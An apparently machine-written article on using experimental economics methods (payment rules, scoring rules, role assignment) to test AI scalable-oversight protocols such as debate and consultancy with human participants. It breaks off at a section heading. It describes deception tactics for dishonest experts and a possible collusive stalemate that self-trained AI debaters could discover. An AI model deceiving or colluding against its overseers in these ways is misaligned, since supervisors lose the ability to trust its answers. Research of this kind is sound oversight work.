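# Experimental economics methods for testing scalable oversight protocols

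## What is being tested, and why test it on people first?

Scalable oversight means supervising a system correctly on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. A scalable oversight protocol is a set of rules that specifies who speaks and in what order, what the supervisor sees, and who earns a reward for what. Researchers devised these protocols for AI systems, but the rules require only a better informed party who advises or argues (the expert) and a less informed party who decides (the judge), so people can play both parts. Economists have long paid volunteers to play such games in laboratories to learn how people behave under a given set of rules, and much of their method also applies to oversight protocols.

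A large language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. A patient with no medical training who asks about a symptom gets a fluent answer whether or not it is sound, and has no straightforward way to tell. Asking patients to rate the answers does not solve this. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

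### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way around the problem. Two experts each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one expert's gain is the other's loss, and each tries only to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one expert proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The Alaska expert then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali expert replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports, because each expert has a motive to raise whatever the other left out.

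The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues show how this could work when the judge must decide how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, a question too large for any judge to answer alone. One expert, Alice, gives a total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then has to divide that half again, and so on until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty halvings, and the judge only has to do addition and test one number for primality. In complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. A judge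 who just checks a single proposed answer can settle only problems in the class NP, which is believed to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when people read ordinary prose is an empirical question.

Michael and colleagues turned debate into a procedure that people could follow. The questions concern a science fiction story that two experts have read and the judge has not. The experimenter creates this information asymmetry by withholding the story from the judge. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one of them correct, and states an initial probability for each. Both experts write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The judge, the first expert and the second expert then write in turn. An expert has 750 characters per turn and may use up to 250 of them to quote the story verbatim.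 The software highlights these quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. The quotations in one round can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. On each turn the judge gives new probabilities and either stops or accepts a small penalty for another round.

Consultancy, their comparison protocol, removes one of the experts. The other argues for a randomly assigned answer, so half of all consultants defend a false one. The judge and consultant take turns until the judge ends the exchange. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that a judge would see as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a single adviser may be lying and nobody else can object. The even split is deliberately harsh, since a real system might be right much more than half the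 time. In a milder variant, open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it would choose itself.

Direct answering is the baseline in which the judge gets no expert help. For the story questions, it would amount to a coin toss, because the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates.

### Sandwiching

Someone has to know the right answer to tell whether a protocol worked. Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment on sandwiching, a design proposed the year before, which places a model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who understand the task but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires, try to get reliable results from a model that is more capable than they are but not reliably inclined to help. Specialists who can do the task check the result only at the end. In the medical case, people who are not clinicians would try to make a model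 give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook, and clinicians would then mark the outcome.

The experiment was simpler. An answer key replaced the specialists, and the non-experts could only chat with the model. Five people answered 100 specialised exam questions. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Without help, the participants scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories. With the model, they improved by up to 36 percentage points and beat the model working alone by about 10 points. These figures exclude one person from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model's best result. The design requires non-experts who do worse than the model, so the exclusion is consistent with it, but Bowman and colleagues based the exclusion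 on the scores, and it leaves four people per task.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert describes software in everyday language, a strong model builds it, and success is measured by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would have achieved. Michael and colleagues changed the design by putting people in the place of the capable model and creating the knowledge gap by hiding the story.

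### A protocol as a game

An oversight protocol is a game in the economist's sense because it specifies the players, what each knows and may do, and what each receives at the end. To predict how people will play, economists look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The protocol's designer wants an equilibrium in which even experts who care only about winning tell the truth.

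The simplest case is the sender–receiver game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player acts on it. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, begin with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church knows whether the British troops are staying home, setting out by land or setting out by sea, and hangs no lantern, one lantern or two. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and decides what warning to give. Both gain only if the warning fits the facts, so there is an equilibrium, called full revelation, in which Revere learns everything the sexton knows from the lanterns. In another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, the sexton hangs lanterns at random and Revere ignores them. Revere has no reason to heed random signals, and the sexton has no reason to signal carefully if Revere ignores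 the lanterns.

Lewis's players want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in the paper from which the survey takes its title, worked out what happens when the sender's interests diverge somewhat from the receiver's. The sender then blurs the message, in effect reporting only the range in which the truth lies. Cai and Wang (2003) built a version with actual numbers for *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The sender sees a number $s$, which is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action $a$ from 1 to 9. Their payoffs in points are

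$$u_R = 110 - 10\,|s - a|^{1.4}, \qquad u_S = 110 - 10\,|s + d - a|^{1.4}$$

so the receiver wants to match the number and the sender wants the receiver to overshoot it by $d$. When $d$ is 0.5, honesty pays. A sender who sees a 5 would ideally like the receiver to choose 5.5, and the 5 that follows an honest report is closer to that than the 7 that would follow a lie. The most informative equilibrium is full revelation, and the receiver earns 110 points every time. When $d$ is 4, a sender who sees a 1 would like the receiver to choose 5 and so is tempted to report a 5. A receiver who expects this cannot take the report at face value, and the only equilibrium left is babbling: the receiver chooses 5 regardless and earns 71.59 points on average.

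Cai and Wang's participants did not babble, though. When $d$ was 4 and the message was 5, 43.75% of the true numbers were 1 and only 5% were 9, so the messages carried information that they could not have carried in equilibrium. People's behavior can therefore differ from the equilibrium prediction in ways that matter for oversight.

In theory, a consultant's bare assertions should teach the judge nothing. Messages in these games are cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not itself change the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. Wolitzky (2024) observes in the MIT lecture notes *Lecture 4* that if the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, every equilibrium is uninformative. A consultant with an assigned answer is in that position. Anything the judge does learn must therefore come from material the consultant cannot fake, such as a genuine quotation, or from play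 that falls short of equilibrium. Debate needs checkable material as well. Irving and colleagues remark that two experts cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate adds a second expert with a motive to find and reveal the evidence that the first would rather leave out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states the hoped-for result as a theorem. One expert's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts a claim, and the other's is one minus that probability. Wherever a debate protocol of the required kind exists, the expert arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff. The judge in that theorem is a formal procedure, so the theorem can't establish whether human judges stay accurate when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already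 raised that question.

### People in place of machines

Machines were nowhere near able to debate in natural language when Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They proposed replacing every machine in the debate protocol with a person, so that two people argue and a third judges. This would let research on the human side begin before the machines were ready, and they expected its results to stay relevant as training algorithms changed, because people would not. They saw whether people judge well enough for debate to work as a major uncertainty that only experiments could resolve. A judge with a strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and then reject the correction, in which case debate would amplify the bias. They guessed that debate helps if judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm if they are below it, but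 they did not know which side people fall on. They thought even a negative result would be useful, and that it might be easier to believe than a positive one because they expected alignment to become harder as systems became more capable.

Such experiments are meant to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Honest debaters might beat unpractised liars but lose to practised ones, so the experimenter has to train the debaters, or select good ones, before measuring how well the judge performs.

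Irving and Askell also set requirements for the task. The experimenter must know the true answer, the false one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must be able to check some facts, but neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the limit, because that would make the opponent irrelevant. Human signs of lying, such as tone of voice or a long pause, should not reveal who is lying. In their own informal trials, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest side usually won. But a judge could undermine the test by asking both sides to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is much easier when describing a real picture than when inventing one. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the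 question, the honest expert never noticed, and the liar won.

Irving and Askell's original reason for using people as experts no longer holds. Michael and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a debater in 2023, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trains models for the role. Human experts are still useful because an experimenter can pay a person to pursue a goal, while a model told to defend a falsehood may not argue as well as it could.

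### What the economics laboratory adds

An ordinary user study would have people use a protocol, count their correct answers and ask what they thought of it. Cai and Wang could also set how far an adviser's interests diverged from a client's, which nobody can observe outside the laboratory. They chose the divergence, $d$, attached points to it and decided who saw the number. Because they had worked out in advance what each equilibrium would yield, they could tell that participants were communicating more than the theory allows, which an accuracy figure alone would not have shown.

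Control of this kind also lets an experimenter change the rules and keep everything else the same. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) tells how the field began. In classroom markets that Edward Chamberlin described in 1948, Harvard students received cards stating what a good was worth to them or what it cost them to supply, then walked around the room looking for a trading partner. In 39 of 46 sessions they made more trades than the theory of supply and demand predicts, and Chamberlin concluded that the theory was inadequate. Vernon Smith, who had taken part as a student, later ran similar markets under different rules. Buyers and sellers called out their bids and offers publicly, and the market reopened for several "days" with the same values and costs. The results were now very close to the theory's predictions, which astonished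 Smith. Chamberlin's result had seemed to be a fact about people, but it depended heavily on the trading rules.

If rules matter that much, it makes sense to test them before relying on them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2002), in its *Press release* on Smith's Nobel prize, singled out his "wind-tunnel tests", which are laboratory trials of new market designs, for example for deregulated electricity, before they are used in practice. Before the British government sold its third-generation mobile phone licences in 2000, for about $34 billion, the economists designing the auction had people play it for money in a laboratory and found potential flaws in their early designs. They also had officials play some of the roles, which proved a good way to explain the problem to them. The Zurich Center for Market Design's page *Experimental Market Design* still describes such work as testing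 markets before they launch.

The economist Lynne Kiesling (2007) defends comparing laboratory markets to wind tunnels because a laboratory market captures the most salient features of the real one, though not all of them, and can reveal consequences that its designer could not have foreseen. In the telecoms case, the bidders in both the laboratory and the actual auction were human. In an oversight experiment, by contrast, the judge may be much like the person who will one day supervise an AI system, but the person playing the expert stands in for a machine that may argue far better than any participant.

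Michael and colleagues used some of the economists' methods. They hid the story from the judges, scored them with a formula that rewards honest probabilities, and ranked all participants on leaderboards. But they paid the judges by the hour regardless of score, so the judges had to supply their own motivation to score well.

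## How can payment give participants the goals of a judge, an honest expert or a liar?

Volunteers in a debate experiment have no reason of their own to care which answer a stranger picks to a question about a science fiction story. The experimenter has to give them a reason and know what it is, because the defeat of a false answer counts in a protocol's favour only if the expert defending that answer was trying to win. Economists do this with induced preferences, which are goals that a payment rule gives to participants. Vernon Smith set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976) and developed it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) and *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982).

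In the simplest case that Smith describes, the experimenter gives a buyer in a laboratory market a table showing how much the buyer will be paid for each unit of an imaginary good. Without that promise, the buyer would have no reason to acquire the good. Likewise, an expert has no reason to want a particular verdict from a judge until the experimenter promises, say, $10 for it. The experimenter does not need to know how much the expert values money. If an action $a$ earns $M(a)$ dollars and the expert's satisfaction $u$ rises with every dollar, the action with the largest $M(a)$ also has the largest $u(M(a))$. This assumes that the expert knows what each action will earn. If earnings depend on chance, the expert's attitude to risk also matters.

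### What Smith's conditions demand of a debate

In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), Healy lists four conditions from Smith's work that a payment scheme must meet: nonsatiation, saliency, dominance and privacy. A fifth, parallelism, concerns whether laboratory results hold elsewhere.

Nonsatiation means that participants always prefer more of the reward to less when choosing more has no drawback. Money usually meets this condition. A place on a leaderboard may not, because a judge who is far ahead of or far behind everyone else gains nothing by doing slightly better. In a debate, both experts, including the one who is losing, should want every additional percentage point of the judge's belief in their answer.

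A participant's pay is salient if it depends on their actions in a way they understand. Healy's example of pay that is not salient is the show-up fee, which participants keep whatever they do. Experimenters running a debate therefore have to reward judges for their verdicts and experts for persuading the judge, and make sure everyone understands these rules, for instance with a short quiz before the first round.

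Even salient pay can be too small to matter. Dominance requires it to outweigh participants' other motives, and Smith warns that people also care about the effort of deciding, the outcome itself, and what others earn. In two of his markets, he paid traders a five-cent commission on top of their profits to compensate for the effort of trading. A debate also takes considerable effort, since the judge has to read up to 1,500 characters of argument per round and the experts have to search a story of nearly 28,000 characters for useful quotations.

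Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs, so that envy, fairness or the wish to come first does not influence them. A debate experiment can only partly meet this condition, because the judge has to know the protocol's rules, including that the experts profit from winning. But the experimenter can keep individual earnings secret and need not tell a dishonest expert how much a deceived judge loses. Michael and colleagues also hid the participants' identities from one another until they had filled out a feedback form at the end of each debate.

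### A payment table for three people

Suppose the experimenter pays the judge $10 for choosing the correct answer and pays $10 to whichever expert defended the answer the judge chose.

| The judge chooses | Judge | Expert assigned the correct answer | Expert assigned the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| the false answer | $0 | $0 | $10 |

A judge who thinks answer A is 70% likely to be correct expects $7 from choosing A and $3 from choosing B, so they should choose A. Each expert should do whatever makes the judge most likely to choose their answer. The experts' earnings always add up to $10, so the game is zero-sum, as debate theory assumes.

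The same rule creates both the honest expert and the liar, who differ only in the answer the experimenter assigned to them. An "honest expert" is therefore just an expert whose assigned answer is correct. This expert has exactly the same interests as the judge, but isn't paid for being truthful, and earns the same $10 whether they win the debate with a genuine quotation or an invented detail. Michael and colleagues saw at least one debate in which the expert defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

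An experimenter who wants an expert to prefer the truth, whatever it is, can pay that expert whenever the judge is right. The expert and the judge then have the same goal, which removes the conflict of interest that the protocol was supposed to handle. For consultancy, the experimenter tosses a coin to choose which of the two expert columns to use. In open consultancy, an expert paid for persuasion should pick whichever answer is easier to defend, which will usually but not always be the true one.

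### Paying a judge to state a belief

The table gives the same incentive to a judge who is 51% sure of an answer and one who is 99% sure, so the judge's choice shows only which answer they think is more likely. Healy shows how an experimenter can learn more by adding options. Suppose a correct bet pays $10, and the judge can instead take $7.50 for certain. A judge who is indifferent to risk will then bet on answer A only when more than 75% sure of it. Adding more options narrows the range the judge's belief could fall in, and with enough of them the experimenter can infer an exact probability.

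A scoring rule offers all these options at once. The judge reports a probability $q$ for answer A and receives $S(q,1)$ if A is correct and $S(q,0)$ if it is not. A judge whose actual belief is $p$ expects

$$G(q \mid p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is proper if no report gives a higher expected score than $q = p$, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

The most obvious rule, the linear one, fails this test. It sets the judge's score equal to the probability they gave to the correct answer. The quadratic rule subtracts the square of the judge's error from 1, and the logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For a judge who is 70% sure of A, the expected scores are as follows.

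| Reported probability of A | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

Under the linear rule, the judge, like anyone whose belief is above 50%, does best by reporting 100%. Under the other two, the judge does best by reporting 70%. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, since a judge who reports 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity.

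If the quadratic score pays $10 a point, a report of 50% guarantees $7.50, while a report of 70% pays either $9.10 or $5.10. A cautious judge might prefer the guarantee. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number, and the judge wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. A judge who reports 70% has a 91% chance of winning if A is correct and a 51% chance if it is not, the same numbers as the quadratic scores. People who want the best overall chance of winning should now tell the truth, however much they dislike risk. Hossain and Okui's participants reported probabilities more accurately under this rule than under the quadratic one, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when each participant used only one of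 the two rules.

### Misreporting under a correct rule

In theory, a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy, but participants may still misreport. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule on a task in which the right report was obvious. They told students the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten, and then asked how likely it was that the selected urn was red. They offered an $8 prize and told students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning it. When the screen also showed the chance of winning under each outcome as students moved a slider, 41.5% of reports were false. With the same prize and assurance but without those numbers, 21.7% were false.

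When the true chance was not 50%, students who saw the numbers shaded 28.3% of their reports towards 50%, compared with 5.8% among students who did not see them. Shading is tempting because it costs so little. If the true chance is 80%, an honest report gives an 84% chance of winning and a report of 70% gives 83%, a difference of eight cents on average with an $8 prize. The lower report also raises the chance of winning if the blue urn comes up from 36% to 51%. One student explained that a 50–50 report meant a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards the middle, but 32.5% of reports were still false. In another version, students learned the numbers only through feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

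Paying online participants for accuracy may not make their answers more accurate. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared two paid methods, the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, with unpaid introspection, in which participants just state a probability. In a common version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, participants make a series of choices between a prize that they win if the event occurs and the same prize with a stated chance of 1%, 2% and so on. The experimenter then carries out one of these choices at random. Both paid methods took more time and effort than introspection, with no clear gain in accuracy, and the binarized rule led to larger errors. A summary from the researchers' network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that participants who were good with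 probabilities made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method but not under the binarized rule.

These results suggest that a debate experiment should assure judges that honest reports serve them best, without showing them the scoring formula. Few participants will want to see it. Danz and colleagues offered 60 students the details at the end of the session, and only one asked for them. By contrast, Michael and colleagues showed their judges a bar graph of the score they would receive if either answer were correct, which changed with the probabilities they entered. The graph may not have led judges to shade their reports, because the scoring rule was logarithmic and no money depended on it.

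Shading would do little harm to judge accuracy, since a report that moves from 80% to 65% still favours the same answer. It would do more harm to comparisons of confidence, because it shrinks the difference between a protocol that leaves judges 90% sure and one that leaves them 60% sure. Danz and colleagues showed how serious this can be by repeating a well-known study of gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, when participants did not see the numbers, but this difference disappeared when they did.

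The wording of the question can also bias a judge's answer. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people prefer bets that depend on their own ability, and that participants overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18% under a method that should have made honesty optimal. Asking a judge "How likely is it that your verdict is right?" makes the bet depend on the judge's ability, so asking "How likely is answer A?" is safer.

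### The scoring formula in the New York debates

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

$$S_{\text{judge}} = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is the logarithmic rule. To prove that the formula is strictly proper, they show that a judge who misreports loses, on average, an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report. This measure of how far apart two probability distributions are is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 90% loses 0.22 points.

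The second term puts a price on evidence. A judge who is 80% sure, and is right in 80% of such cases, expects a score of

$$0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 = -0.72$$

before the penalty. At 90%, the expected score is −0.47. Suppose the judge expects another round to leave them 90% sure of one answer or the other. (To be consistent, a judge who is now at 80% must expect to keep the same favourite seven times out of eight and to switch the eighth time.) The round improves the expected score by 0.25 and costs 0.05, so it is well worth taking.

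Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 because a judge who is already 90% sure needs to gain only two percentage points of confidence to offset it. Undecided judges need a larger gain. Moving from 50% to 60% raises the expected score by only 0.03, so a judge at 50% who expects no more than that from the next round, and nothing from later ones, should stop immediately and accept a score of −1.

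In practice, judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. Judges in consultancies chose the correct answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the outset and stopping. A judge who was right that often and always reported 74% would have averaged about −0.83 before penalties. The consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so penalties can explain at most 0.2 of the 0.41 difference between that score and the actual average. The rest comes from reports that did not match how often the judges were right, since confident errors lower a logarithmic score sharply.

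Judges also tended to stop too early, and Michael and colleagues suspect that their formula failed to account for the time and effort of another round. Converting the scores to money shows how large the problem could be. Suppose judges start each debate with $10, lose $1.50 for every point below zero, and can report only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so even the worst verdict leaves them a few cents before penalties. Going from 80% to 90% confidence is then worth 38 cents, less a penalty of 7.5 cents. Few people would read two more arguments and write a reply for the remaining 30 cents.

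Smith's remedy, a commission, is awkward here because any fee above 7.5 cents per round would give judges a reason to prolong debates after they had stopped learning from them. The experimenter also cannot calculate the right fee because, as Smith admits, the experimenter sets the payment for an action but does not observe how much effort it takes the participant.

The formula also scores only the judge's final probabilities, although judges state probabilities after every round and the experts see them. Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to misreport before the final round, because the rule would be proper at any round. But a judge loses nothing by exaggerating their doubts earlier, and might gain if this prompts an expert to produce better evidence. Scoring a randomly chosen round would give judges a reason to be honest in every round.

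### Experts who both gain from a stalemate

Each expert's score was $\log_2$ of the judge's final probability for that expert's answer. Michael and colleagues did not penalise experts for long debates, because a penalty would have given an expert who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly by arguing badly. The table compares their scores with a linear payment to each expert of $10 times the same probability.

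| Judge's final probability for the correct answer | Honest expert's score | Dishonest expert's score | Total | Linear payment, honest / dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | $5.00 / $5.00 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −2.64 | $8.00 / $2.00 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −3.47 | $9.00 / $1.00 |
| 98% | −0.03 | −5.64 | −5.67 | $9.80 / $0.20 |

The experts' combined logarithmic score is highest when the judge is completely undecided, which gives them a common interest that debate theory rules out. Suppose they are evenly matched and can either leave the judge at 50% or have a decisive exchange that is equally likely to leave the judge 90% sure of either side. Leaving the judge at 50% gives each expert −1. The decisive exchange gives each an expected score of −1.74, the average of −0.15 and −3.32, so both would do better on average if neither quoted the most telling passages.

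There is little sign that this happened in New York. Human debates moved the judge by 0.09 bits of information per round, compared with 0.01 in human consultancies, and the experts did not know whom they were debating. But an AI system trained on a vast number of debates against a copy of itself would have far more opportunity to discover the advantage of a stalemate.

With the linear payment, the two experts' payments always total $10, and the stalemate and the decisive exchange are both worth an expected $5 to each expert. The linear formula fails for judges because it rewards exaggerated reports, but experts don't have this problem because they are not reporting their own beliefs. A risk-averse expert would still prefer the stalemate. The experimenter can remove this preference as the binarized rule does, by offering a single $10 prize and drawing the winner at random, with each expert's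 chance of winning equal to the judge's final probability for their answer.

One advantage of the logarithmic payment is that it gives an expert who is losing badly a strong reason to keep trying. Raising the judge's probability from 10% to 20% earns 1 point, while raising it from 80% to 90% earns 0.17. The linear payment is $1 for either increase. Michael and colleagues worry that their dishonest experts may have given up too easily, and an experimenter who shares that worry might reasonably keep the logarithmic payment.

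### An hourly wage and a leaderboard

The hourly wage of the New York judges fails the test of saliency, because it is in effect a show-up fee that grows with time. Places on the three leaderboards (one for judges, one for defenders of correct answers and one for defenders of false ones) did depend on what participants did, and participants could see how. But nobody knows how much a higher place was worth to each of them.

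There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Smith accepts that people may attach a "game value" to make-believe profits, and sees no problem as long as they prefer more points to fewer, because game value then motivates them in the same direction as money. Twelve of the 19 participants came from the university's debating team, so many probably wanted to win. The hourly wage also compensated participants for effort. This matters most for the dishonest experts, who often took longer to write their statements. With a fixed prize per debate, they would have earned less per hour than honest experts who won just as often. The experiments on belief elicitation also give little reason to think that paying for each report would have made the probabilities more accurate.

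That last argument applies only partly to judges. In the urn experiment, students had just read the probability they were supposed to report, whereas a judge has to work it out from conflicting arguments and scattered quotations. Money might make judges more careful even if it does not make them more candid. It might also make them more cautious, because a judge who reports 99% for the wrong answer drops only some places on a leaderboard but would lose nearly all of the $10 in the scheme above. The poor scores in consultancy make this a serious possibility.

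Smith also warns that when participants only act as if profits were real, the results are more likely to depend on the experimenter, the group of participants and the complexity of the task. Six of the New York participants belonged to the research team, so they had other reasons to take the work seriously. Ordinary students recruited by a laboratory may not try as hard for a place on a leaderboard.

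Leaderboards also make participants want to come first, which privacy is meant to prevent. This can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. For example, a judge who is 80% sure in the last debate may need a score of at least −0.1 to take first place. An honest report earns at best −0.32, so the judge has to report 94% or more and hope to be right. Michael and colleagues reduced the temptation by asking participants to maximise their average score over all their debates, because one gamble has little effect on a long average. Experimenters who run only a few rounds per participant would do better to show people only their own scores.

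### Reluctance to lie

Some people dislike lying, and the payment table doesn't account for this. Suppose a lie would raise the chance that the judge picks the false answer from 30% to 45%. If a win pays $10, the lie is worth $1.50 on average, so an expert who would give up $2 to avoid telling it will stay honest. The payment then fails the test of dominance. Each of the motives on Smith's list could contribute. The expert may find lying unpleasant, regret leaving someone with a false belief, or feel sorry for a judge who loses money.

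This reluctance makes a protocol look safer than it would against an expert without scruples, because judges are right more often when liars hold back. The effect on a comparison between debate and consultancy is harder to predict. A lone consultant deceives someone who has no other source of help, which may trouble people more than making a weak case against an opponent. If so, the experts' scruples would improve the results of consultancy more than those of debate, and the experiment would understate the advantage of debate. Cai and Wang's senders, who revealed more than theory predicts, may have been reluctant to lie, but people who did not think through how a receiver would interpret their messages could have produced the same data.

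An experimenter can address participants' reluctance to lie by telling everyone, including the judge, that the rules oblige some experts to defend a false answer, so that lying breaks no trust. Another option is to recruit people used to arguing for whichever side they are given, as Michael and colleagues did. They also discussed tactics with participants in regular feedback sessions. One tip for dishonest consultants was to say, if asked for evidence on the other side, that the story contained none. These consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so scruples did not stop them from lying, although paying them to deceive might have made them better at it.

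Varying the prize would test this. If dishonest experts win more often for $20 than for $10, then $10 was not enough to outweigh their other motives. The experimenter should also raise the prize for honest experts. If both groups improve equally, the extra money probably made them try harder, and if only the liars improve, it probably overcame a reluctance to lie. Some economists instead charge experts for lying, so that they know at least part of the deterrent.

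### Paying for truth requires an answer key

An expert's payment depends only on which answer the judge chose. A judge's payment depends on which answer is true, so the experimenter has to know the truth in advance. Michael and colleagues relied on the answer each question's writer had marked correct. After the debates, the experts rated 10% of these answers arguable and about 3% wrong or probably wrong. On such questions, the formula rewards a judge for guessing what the writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues accept this, and told participants how the questions were written so that everyone could take it into account.

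An experimenter who knows the right answer can measure how well a debate leads participants who don't know it to that answer. In *Method in Experiment* (2002), Smith describes using this kind of knowledge to compare procedures by which a group decides how much to spend on a public good. He had given every participant a payoff table, so he could calculate the best outcome for the group and measure how close each procedure came to it. A Nobel laureate in economics objected that anyone who knew the best outcome could simply impose it, and Smith felt "like an anthropologist on Mars". Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the best outcome, so nobody can impose it.

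Smith's reply applies equally to debate, but an employer cannot use the laboratory's rewards for judges on questions that nobody else can answer. It can still use the rewards for experts, because these depend only on the judge's verdict. To reward supervisors for accuracy, the employer could mix in questions with known answers and pay for those, provided that the supervisors cannot tell which they are, or could delay payment until the correct answers emerge. Otherwise, supervisors will work for a wage, as the judges in New York did, and an experiment that pays generously for accuracy may overestimate how carefully they will read.

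## How should participants be assigned to roles and matched over repeated rounds?

The experimenter has to decide who becomes a judge, who becomes an expert, and whether the same people meet again, and these decisions affect the results. If confident speakers volunteer to be experts, judges will face unusually persuasive people. If a judge meets the same expert ten times, the expert has a reason to build trust in the early rounds and exploit it later.

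### Drawing lots for roles and answers

Economists usually assign roles at random. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) randomly assigned each student to be a judge or one of two opposed experts, and students kept the same role throughout the session. Any difference in how honest or talkative the judges and experts already were was therefore due to chance.

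Debate complicates random assignment to roles because not everyone can argue well, and Irving and Askell wanted debaters whom the experimenter had trained or selected. The experimenter can recruit skilled people as experts and then randomly assign the answer each must defend. Randomizing answers matters more than randomizing roles, because if the better debaters tended to defend true answers, judges would look accurate under almost any protocol.

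Michael and colleagues assigned the answers at random but rotated the roles. Two or three participants usually read each story and acted as experts, and each of the others could judge one question about it. This saved a lot of reading, since the same experts could debate several questions before different judges. It also meant that many judges had practised lying. Someone who has falsely told a judge that the story contains no evidence for the other answer will probably recognise the same lie from a consultant. Few people who supervise AI systems will have had such practice, so fixed roles are better for studying ordinary supervisors and rotating roles for studying trained ones.

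An experimenter could also let experts choose which answer to defend, as in open consultancy. This is more realistic, but it produces few lies to study. Suppose experts choose the true answer 90% of the time. In 100 consultancies, only ten would test whether judges can reject a false answer. If judges believed four of the ten lies, the true rate of deception could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. With 50 false answers and 20 successful deceptions, the range would narrow to between 28% and 54%. The ten lies would also be an unrepresentative sample, because experts would tend to lie when the false answer was easy to defend or when they were good at lying.

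Drawing lots avoids both problems. Before revealing the result of the draw, the experimenter can still ask the experts which answer they would have chosen, and so learn how often open consultancy would start from a false answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) went further and had a consultant defend both answers to every question in separate runs, so true and false answers came from exactly the same questions.

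### What to call the roles

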